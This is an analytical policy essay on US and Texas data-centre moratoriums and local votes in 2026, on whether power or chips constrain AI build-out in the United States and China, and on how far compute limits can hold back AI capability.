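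In March, the Associated Press judged that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). Democrats have since won both. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. That is still short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from President Trump, who wants more data centres. The sponsors would also have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January.

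### The Texas pauses

Texas has gone further than Congress. A quarter of the planned American AI build-out is due to take place there, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". By the following summer, angry rural communities and a re-election campaign had changed his position.

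On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on connecting new data centres to the grid until regulators had audited them. The audit covers each project's financing, tax breaks, electricity, water, effects on neighbours and ownership, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed "Batch Zero", the study that would have determined how much power the first group of large sites could have.

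ERCOT had requests from large users for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The data-centre share is roughly 427 gigawatts, or 14 times what Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need. Companies could not have built most of this capacity soon, so the queue is much larger than the amount of construction the pause can prevent.

The August order applied to new grid connections. It did not disconnect operating sites or directly restrict developers that planned to generate all their own power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centres could face delays and noted that many other projects fell outside the order.

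Abbott closed part of this gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits to data-centre projects until the audits were complete (Cobler (2026), *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). A large gas plant needs an air permit from that regulator, so a developer could no longer escape the pause just by leaving the grid. Projects that already had their permits could continue. The September order has no fixed end date (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*). ERCOT expected to finish its audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

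Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter freeze. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and plans to block all data-centre approvals until the Legislature passes protections for residents, as Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports. She wants companies to pay for their own electrical infrastructure, protect local water, hire union workers and stop using confidentiality agreements that hide projects from the public. She also says communities should have a say in whether and how data centres operate, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026).

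Her freeze may also leave approved projects untouched. She told Fox News she did not think she could stop them, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The article also describes a Texas Senate bill, SB 338, that could supply the rules she is waiting for. The bill covers cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks, and a majority of the state's senators have signed on as authors.

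If the Legislature passes such a bill by the end of its 140-day session in late May and Hinojosa lifts the freeze then, Texas will have paused grid connections for about ten months. If she waits until SB 338 takes effect on 1 September 2027, the pause will have lasted almost thirteen months.

### The local votes of November 2026

Reports give different counts of the data-centre measures American voters decided on 3 November because they rely on different trackers. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, from a website called Data Centers on the Ballot. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) gives nearly 40. The elections reference site Ballotpedia has the most complete published count. Montminy (2026) used it in *Data Centers on the Ballot* to list 41 local measures in ten states, 40 of which went against data centres.

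Voters had also decided six measures earlier in the year, all against data centres. That brings the 2026 total to 47 by 13 November, and voters chose to limit development in 46 of them. Both figures match McCauley's Ballotpedia article, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

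Montminy lists 50 measures for the whole year, including three scheduled for December. Of these, 24 were bans or temporary pauses, nine concerned a particular project, seven set rules for approvals or zoning, and ten were non-binding questions. Mother Jones therefore overstates the results when it reports that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted planned ones.

Many of the bans apply only above 25 megawatts, which is enough for about 14,000 H100s. A developer could avoid them by linking smaller sites in several towns. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays. Some towns have stricter rules. Urbana, Ohio, voted to ban new data centres except certain ones below 7.5 megawatts, and Hubbard, Ohio, voted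 to ban them at any size.

States have moved more slowly than towns. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to halt permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*. At least 21 Maine municipalities had adopted similar restrictions. In Ohio, campaigners failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed to put a statewide ban above 25 megawatts on the 2026 ballot. They are trying again for 2027 and have asked state lawmakers for a 12-month moratorium in the meantime, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

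### What the voters objected to

Voters had concerns other than AI safety, so these results are not a mandate to slow AI. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people worried mainly about electricity bills, and also about noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Mother Jones traces the movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from xAI's site and demanded a say in what companies build near their homes.

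An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result is weak evidence of concern about AI itself. Angela Huffman, who campaigned against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she does not oppose AI in general.

Supporters of a moratorium can reply that refusing a building permit prevents models from being trained there, whether the reason is noise or AI risk. That is true while the refusal lasts, but how long it lasts depends partly on voters' motives. A developer that pays for its own power plant, recycles its cooling water and builds away from houses removes most of the objections, and can then train any model it likes. The industry has started to do this. After the election, a trade group called Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on transparency,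 community investment, and avoiding strain on local power and water.

The votes may still make local officials hesitate to approve data centres in places that have no ban. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta.

### Why a freeze takes effect late

A freeze on new permits does not affect sites that already have them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects "vested rights", which let an owner finish a project under the rules that applied when it was approved. WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits or are already under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

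If a site takes *L* years to open after its last permit, a freeze that begins at time *t* has no effect on operating capacity until *t* + *L*. For a site like OpenAI's at Abilene, *L* is about two years. Suppose a country opens 4 gigawatts of such sites a year and freezes permits for the whole of 2027:

| Year | Opens without a freeze | Opens with a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 GW | 4 GW |
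| 2028 | 4 GW | 4 GW |
| 2029 | 4 GW | 0 GW |
| 2030 | 4 GW | 4 GW, or more if builders catch up |

With a two-year gap between permit and opening, the Texas pause of August 2026 would start to reduce new capacity in about August 2028. It would affect faster projects, such as xAI's 122-day build, earlier.

The date also depends on which permit the authority refuses. Zoning approval comes early, so a zoning ban mostly stops sites that would have opened years later. A grid connection comes near the end, so Abbott's pause on connections could delay a building already under construction if its owner started work before securing power.

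This delay helps explain why local bans have done little so far. Tom's Hardware reports more than 300 bans but only three delayed projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts it expects to come online by 2027. The article doesn't explain how the delays were counted, and many towns may have banned data centres when nobody had proposed one. The $18 billion of blocked projects that INFORMS reported also looks small next to the build-out, since it would pay for only a little over half of a one-gigawatt site at Abilene's price.

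S. 4214 would work much faster, because construction already under way could not "proceed". Sites months from opening would not open, and companies would have to store the chips they had ordered for them or install them in buildings that already had room. But the bill would cost its opponents much more, and with billions of dollars in unfinished buildings, they would have strong reason to challenge it in court.

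A moratorium also benefits companies that have already built data centres. National Law Review notes that when permits are hard to get, owners of existing data centres face less new competition and can charge higher rents. The largest AI developers already control a lot of capacity, so a moratorium could protect them from smaller rivals that have yet to build.

### Where the data centres would go instead

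A company that can't build in one place may build in another. After Ohio's votes, the obvious alternative is a friendlier county, and a state freeze can send developers to another state. Other places may then restrict building too. DCD reported in September that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, had voted to pause new applications.

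A national freeze would give companies a reason to go abroad. Singapore's limits on data centres led developers to move across the border to Johor. The chip rule of November 2026 would not stop an American company from doing the same. Elon Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by writing that data centres in space looked attractive, though nobody has yet built one on a useful scale.

The case for a freeze would be weaker if companies built their data centers abroad instead. The computing power would still exist, so the next model might come only slightly later. The United States would also have less control over the sites, since it could not inspect them or cut off their electricity. Each extra site that held a model's weights would be another target for thieves.

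The bill's findings acknowledge part of this problem by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporting a slowdown if other countries also slowed down. The sponsors' answer is the export clause, under which a company could put up a building in Johor but could not send American chips there unless Malaysia passed comparable laws.

The clause is a serious answer because it adds a chokepoint to a permit system that has none. But it would not stop a company from using chips already abroad, and smugglers would have a much larger market. How well it worked would also depend on how far the Commerce Department applied it to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

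### Oversight and the case for conditions

Even a construction freeze that everyone obeyed would not affect existing data centres. A developer could still train a stronger model on the chips it had, then release it with poor safeguards or lose the weights to a thief, without breaking any construction rule. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings Institution, July 2026), Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold companies accountable.

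The moratorium's supporters can answer that they want oversight too. S. 4214 makes the review of AI products one of the terms for ending the freeze, so the freeze is meant to force Congress to act. But the bill also sets terms on jobs, wages, climate and subsidies, and a Congress that agreed on safety reviews might never agree on the rest. The terms are a negotiating position, because no Congress can bind a later one, and a new law could drop the other terms and lift the freeze.

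Conditional permits could bring some oversight without a freeze. The developer gets quick approval in return for accepting rules about how it will run the site. This arrangement suits security especially well because some protections are cheapest to include before construction. A developer can design separate networks for the weights, a single monitored route for outgoing data, strong physical barriers, and separate circuits for customers such as hospitals. Adding these to a finished site may mean shutting part of it down.

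President Biden tried a version of this in January 2025 with Executive Order 14141, which offered AI developers leases on federal land and faster approvals. In return, developers would have had to follow security standards that covered model weights and arrange evaluations of the national-security risks of models developed on the sites. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has also proposed helping companies build quickly if they accept strict security.

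President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which offers faster permitting without those conditions. It mainly covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI. Federal agencies are to shorten environmental reviews, simplify some pollution permits and make federal land available. Developers still need a town's zoning approval and a connection to the local grid, which is where they now meet much of the resistance.

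No American data-centre permit is publicly known to depend on the safety of the models inside, though states and towns are adding other conditions. Texas regulators, for example, want data centres to pay for their grid equipment, post financial security and sign long contracts with minimum bills, according to National Law Review. The Texas audit covers who owns and controls each project, which would also help a security agency, but not who will rent the chips or what they will train.

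Adding questions about AI to existing permits would be difficult, because an agency can impose only the conditions that its governing law allows, and air permit laws cover pollution. A county planning office also has nobody who can judge whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Federal land is the easiest place to start, because the government, as landlord, can write security terms into the lease. Elsewhere, Congress or a state legislature would probably have to create the requirement and name an agency to check compliance.

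The developer also has to want the permit enough to accept the terms. Fast approval is worth little where ordinary approval is already quick, and a company that dislikes the conditions can build in another state. Local bans on data centres could make a guaranteed site with power more valuable by leaving fewer places to build, and the government could then ask for more in exchange.

Conditions on new buildings would still not cover older ones, so a developer could keep its most dangerous model at a site with no security terms. Under S. 4214, the Energy Secretary could inspect existing data centres and make a company's future permits depend on its compliance with the reporting rules. A security law could use the same method to require developers to protect their existing sites before they expand.

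## Which input is scarcest now, in the United States and in China

A government can ask a lot of a developer in return for a fast permit if the project is waiting on that permit, but faster approval doesn't help a site that has every permit and no electrical transformer. Companies, banks and researchers disagree about what is holding up data centres today. Their answers include memory chips, gas turbines and local opposition.

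### What would count as evidence

Finished chips with nowhere to plug them in would be clear evidence of a power shortage, as empty racks in a finished hall with electricity would be of a chip shortage. But companies rarely reveal how many of their chips are idle, and a shortage can exist without leaving either trace. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), points out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A developer whose grid connection slips by a year may be able to postpone the chips or send them to another site, in which case the lack of power delays the project without leaving any chips idle.

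Prices and waiting times are easier to find but harder to interpret. If memory and turbines both become more expensive, both are scarce, but the price rises don't show which one is delaying a particular building. Queues also include buyers who aren't serious. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data-centre power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay.

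The premium companies pay to get an input sooner is better evidence of scarcity, because it is close to the input's shadow price, the value of one more unit. A company with electricity to spare would not pay extra for more.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. They estimated its value in ten countries and then changed one condition at a time. An American site would be worth about $10 billion over its life, and these changes would lower that value:

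| Change | Cost over the life of the site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

A year's delay costs more than paying double for electricity throughout the site's life, because revenue from the chips far exceeds the cost of power. At full capacity the site would take in nearly $200 million a month, or about $2,700 for every megawatt-hour it could draw. Electricity would cost less than 5% of that revenue under the model's main assumptions. An AI developer can therefore outbid most other customers for power, but it still has to wait for the power line.

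The figures depend on guesses about future chip rents, and the researchers call their conclusions tentative. Their comparison also leaves out a chip shortage, though a year's wait for chips would delay the same revenue as a year's wait for power. The model is good evidence that developers care more about getting power soon than getting it cheaply, but it can't show whether power is scarcer than chips.

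### Power in the United States

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects in the United States typically take 24 months from approval to first operation. That is the average of 18 months for sites that start on their own generators and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. They based these figures partly on 20 American projects in Epoch AI's data, in which the two groups averaged 13 and 25 months. They added five months to each average because connection queues have grown and the data may favour unusually fast projects.

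The American average of 24 months is quick by international standards. Of the ten countries, only the United Arab Emirates was faster, at about 22 months before the effects of the war in Iran. Germany took 42 months. The American average would be much longer if companies couldn't generate power on site while they waited for a grid connection.

Much of the wait is for equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, now take more than two years on average to arrive in North America and can take five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the wait was one year before the pandemic. But Zhou, in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, cites a Bloomberg figure of 24 to 30 months before 2020, so it is unclear how much of the delay is new. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova has sold all it can make through 2028.

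Utilities have also had to withdraw promises. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, described how a utility may tell a developer it can supply 500 megawatts in 2027 and later change the date to 2029. To get a connection, developers often have to post large deposits or sign contracts to pay for the power whether or not they use it.

Companies are turning to on-site power to avoid the wait for a grid connection. Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 gigawatts of it in the first part of 2026, including 2.7 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron, according to SemiAnalysis. Google had been the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site, but it is now installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, so these deals and installations are strong evidence that grid connections are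 a binding constraint on these companies.

Sims, in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that developers will delay or cancel 30 to 50% of the AI data centres due to open in the United States in 2026. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts for the year, but only about 5 were under construction at the time. Sightline mainly blamed electrical equipment and power supply. However, some of the projects not under construction may never have been realistic, and an optimistic schedule can slip without any shortage.

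The United States has plenty of electricity for most of the year. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their grid demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. PJM's capacity shortfall also concerns the hours of highest demand. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the difficulty is getting the electricity to the data centres. New transmission lines take years to build, and American companies built only about 700 miles of them a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016.

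Demand is also rising faster than planners expected. NERC projected in 2025 that North America's summer peak would grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, according to Fortune (2026). That is 69% more growth than NERC had projected a year earlier. Because the forecast changed so much in a year, it is a poor basis for precise claims about a shortage in 2030, but utilities still have to use it to order transformers.

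Four Epoch AI researchers, however, argued in December 2025 that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Some later evidence supports them. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would be difficult if electricity were near an absolute limit. Companies can also afford to pay far more for power than they do now, and those that generate their own can open data centres about a year sooner.

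The sceptics are right that a shortage is not a lasting limit on American AI if companies can get around it in 18 months by spending more. But it can still determine how much AI runs in 2027. Getting around it has also become harder since the sceptics wrote, because so many companies want the same turbines.

### Chips in the United States

Chips are scarce too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the supply chain for the chips' processors, memory and packaging as "increasingly strained".

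The shortage is easiest to see in memory. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, said AI data centres were crowding consumer-device makers out of the market. Memory costs for those devices had risen roughly fivefold since early 2025. Micron has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year, and AMD's chief executive says demand for its products exceeds supply, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

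The US government also treats chip capacity as scarce. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a company seeking a licence to sell H200s to China must show that the exports won't reduce the capacity available to American customers.

Chip supply and power supply can be compared by measuring both in gigawatts. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while AI hardware does about 40% more work per watt each year, so the electricity that each year's new chips need grows about 1.8-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.4). At that steady pace, the chips sold in 2025 would account for 13 of the 30 gigawatts, and those sold in 2026 would need about 24 gigawatts.

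The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If it takes the same share in 2026, it will need room for about 17 gigawatts of new chips. Sightline's figures imply that only 8 to 11 gigawatts of new sites will open. On these numbers, buildings with power are scarcer than chips.

The real gap is probably smaller, because some new chips replace old ones in existing halls, others sold late in 2026 will go into buildings that open in 2027, and Sightline may have missed some sites. Sales figures don't show how many chips are idle, because a chipmaker counts a chip as sold whether or not the customer has switched it on. In The Week's *Data centers*, a digest of press commentary, a Wall Street Journal columnist suggests that chipmakers may not know how many of the chips they sell are idle.

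Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says his company's biggest problem is power and "not a compute glut", as Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. His view is useful because Microsoft buys many chips, but he has an interest in getting quicker grid connections. Sam Altman of OpenAI has warned that several chipmakers are counting on orders from the same few customers, who can open only a limited number of data centres.

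Morgan Stanley expects American developers to be 34% short of the power they need through 2028, or about 32 gigawatts, even after they build their own generation. Yet it doesn't expect the shortage to disrupt Nvidia's or Broadcom's sales forecasts for 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, Broadcom Shielded From US Power Crunch; Memory Makers Exposed*. One reason is that data centres are spreading to more countries. The bank's estimate of the shortfall depends on how many planned projects are serious, but its reasoning about sales is plausible, because many of the chips meant for American sites can run abroad if those sites are late.

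Power available at the right place and time therefore probably limits new American sites slightly more than chips do. Companies deliberately keep the two limits close by ordering chips for the data halls they expect to have.

### Where permits hold projects up

A refused permit can look like a power shortage in these figures. The Week reports that state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico that Oracle is involved with. Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company from liability when events outside its control disrupt a contract. A survey of delayed projects could reasonably list the cause as either power or permits.

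Developers have mostly avoided permit problems by building where permits are easy to get. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They attribute much of the American lead in speed to the freedom to pick another state. But they published their paper in June 2026, two months before Texas, one of the states they had in mind, paused new grid connections. In their model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

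The Texas pause could last about that long, so permits may now be the binding constraint for a developer who has land in Texas but no connection. There is little sign yet that permits are limiting the national total, because projects that already have them can continue and other states remain open.

### Power in China

The usual account is that China has plenty of power and too few chips, the reverse of the United States. Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

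Her impressions from a tour are weak evidence, but national figures support them. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and the United States about 4,300. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

Companies have applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. If all were H200s, they would need about 6 gigawatts of data centres and use about 52 terawatt-hours in a full year, or roughly 0.5% of China's generation. A national power shortage is therefore unlikely to be what limits China's AI developers, though a particular site could still lack a power line.

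Abundant power also makes up for less efficient chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent before cooling, while an actual H100 needs about 1.75 kilowatts including cooling, by Epoch AI's usual conversion. Huawei pays for the extra electricity, but the site still has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

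### How many chips China has

Chinese developers get computing power from Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. To compare these sources, researchers convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This method overstates the computing power of chips that rarely reach their peak speed.

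If chips are counted by their rated speed, Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, according to Epoch AI. This is mainly because official Nvidia exports paused after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling in China. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of China will make only 1 to 2% as many AI chips as the United States.

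Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories make more. But by then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times now. Without foreign memory, Huawei's computing output in 2028 would therefore be about 1/(11 × 9), or 1%, of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply would give Huawei eleven times as much memory and raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

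Smuggled chips make up a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Trade records offer some support. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But the true number of smuggled chips could be less than half the middle estimate or more than double it.

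Epoch AI notes that these estimates count only hardware that enters China, so they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese developers can therefore use more computing power than is located in China.

Estimates of China's share of world compute differ partly for this reason. Epoch AI traces chips through customs records and domestic production, and concludes that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, compared with about three-quarters for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and should count as a lower bound. Epoch AI says another of its datasets assigns chips to the country where their owner is based, wherever the chips are, and excludes smuggled ones. But even if China's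 share were 20%, the United States would have more than three times as much.

Money may also hold back some Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They might not be able to afford as many chips as American companies buy, even if the United States allowed the sales. A chip shortage may be one reason they earn so little, since a company with few chips can serve few customers.

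Strict licence conditions, rather than weak demand from Chinese buyers, may explain why very few approved H200s have been delivered. The smuggling, the trips abroad to rent chips and the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that demand is real. The evidence that chips bind in China is stronger than the evidence that power binds in the United States.

### Why the answer varies and moves

The scarcest input in a country may not be the scarcest for a particular company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies this large can reserve memory years ahead, buy turbines in bulk and move chips between their own sites. First-time developers are building almost half of planned American data-centre capacity, according to a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week, and many may lack both chips and a place in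 the grid queue.

Financing can be the binding constraint for a heavily indebted cloud company, though Epoch AI found that it is unlikely to stop Anthropic. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, but its chief executive says it won't expand at any cost.

Which input is scarcest depends partly on where the data centre is. Texas connects new power plants to its grid in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States, because it lets them connect before all the line upgrades are finished. In the western United States, planned data centres account for an average of 10% of forecast electricity demand, and as much as 40% in some areas. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia depends on the Malaysian grid and US export rules, so it faces different limits from a developer whose chips are in Inner Mongolia.

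The scarcest input also depends on the time frame. Over the next six months, companies can use only the data halls that are nearly finished and the chips already in production. By 2028 they can build new gas plants, if they have reserved the turbines. By the early 2030s new transmission lines and chip factories can increase the supply of power and chips, and today's queues are a poor guide to which will be scarcer then.

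Each remedy makes something else scarce. American developers that couldn't get grid connections bought turbines, which then sold out. Turbines also need gas, and Project Jupiter was held up over a pipeline. In China, Huawei's main limit should start to shift from memory to the performance of each chip by 2028. Huawei plans to address this with LogicFolding, which stacks circuits vertically to fit more into the same area, but the first AI chip to use it won't arrive until 2030.

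### What follows for policy

Chip supply already limits Chinese developers, and a US rule that keeps chips from them tightens that limit. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, stopping a shipment of 100,000 keeps it from adding about 5% to its stock. The buyers almost certainly had the electricity to run those chips, so extra power stations in Inner Mongolia would not make up the loss.

Loosening the same rule also has a large effect. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the 879,000 chips that BIS approved would increase China's stock by more than 40% if they were all H200s and all arrived. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. US decisions on exporting older Nvidia chips could therefore matter more to Chinese AI over the next few years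 than anything Huawei is likely to achieve.

The same kind of rule would affect American companies differently. Suppose a developer has ordered enough chips for a 500-megawatt site, and the utility postpones the power from 2027 to 2029. If the government cuts the developer's chip deliveries by a tenth in 2027, nothing changes at that site, because the missing chips would have had no electricity. A company with a powered but empty hall would immediately lose a tenth of its new capacity. The national effect would depend on whether the first company's unused chips could go to the second. The largest companies can move chips between their own sites, which partly protects them from a small cut.

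The US government is loosening the limit on power, which seems to bind at home, while tightening the limit on chips, which binds in China. FERC wants large users connected to the grid faster, and each gigawatt it frees can raise American computing capacity until chips run short. Export controls may also help American buyers, because memory and packaging capacity that would have gone into chips for China can go into chips for them. But those extra chips add to American computing capacity only when the buyers have power to run them.

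## How tight each limit would have to be to hold back capability

Halving a country's usable computing power doesn't make its models half as capable. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a limit that prevents a model this year may not prevent an equally good one next year. How tight a limit has to be depends on how fast efficiency improves and whether the limit also slows that improvement.

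### The case that hardware limits are losing force

US export controls rest on the assumption that chips are a chokepoint for AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this is out of date because smugglers get chips past the controls, developers can improve their models without more chips, and a country can gain as much from using AI widely as from building the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong, cheap open model despite the controls, thanks partly to better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by other models).

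DeepSeek's example shows that a developer can reach a given level of capability with less compute than its American rivals used. It doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with more, and Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute. Wide use matters for economic growth, but it is weak evidence of how capable the best systems become.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put the argument about efficiency into a formula. They start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For a model trained as well as possible with *C* operations, they use

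*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

The loss cannot fall below 1.7 however much compute is used, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that level. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations lowers the loss from about 1.84 to 1.80, and the next tenfold increase lowers it to 1.77.

They then compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Cheaper hardware multiplies what both get for a dollar by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8. The leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. By their formula, the gap in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader is paying more and more for smaller improvements. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, the gap peaks after about ten years. Either way, they conclude that restricting compute may not be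 enough to keep frontier abilities from spreading to everyone.

Models with a small gap in loss can still differ greatly in ability. If one model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and another 90%, the first will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time and the second 12%. Gundlach and colleagues find a milder form of this effect in their calculations, where the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. They are also unsure whether their analysis holds for systems that learn from trial and error or from synthetic data they generate themselves, since those systems no longer just imitate human text.

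Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models within a fixed price range had nearly caught up with the best models overall on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the gap between small and large models seemed to be constant or growing.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object to using compute as a measure of danger. Ukraine's army runs models with a few million parameters on small Nvidia processors, each about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has assembled an image set called Zhousidun for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No compute threshold for frontier training would cover either. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with US export rules.

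The military examples are a good reason not to treat compute limits as a general defence against dangerous AI, but they don't show that the most capable general-purpose systems can do without large amounts of compute. The Chinese models are more relevant to that question, although chips that complied with the rules at the time were not necessarily weak.

Gupta and Reddie would prefer to regulate systems by what they can do in tests. But Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. By then a thief may already have the weights. A compute threshold is a cruder measure, but a regulator can apply it before training starts.

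### How long efficiency takes to make up for a cut

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the 2.8-fold yearly gain applies to every budget. A developer with a hundred times as much compute as its rival keeps that advantage after both adopt a new method, so it will usually reach each new ability first. Even as algorithms improve, a limit on the largest training runs can therefore cover the few companies that will have new abilities first, though it can't keep last year's abilities from smaller developers. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before new abilities spread a "governance window".

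The length of that period depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer whose compute is cut by a factor *k* gets back to its old level after

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute cut to a half | Cut to a tenth | Cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
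| 6-fold | 5 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |

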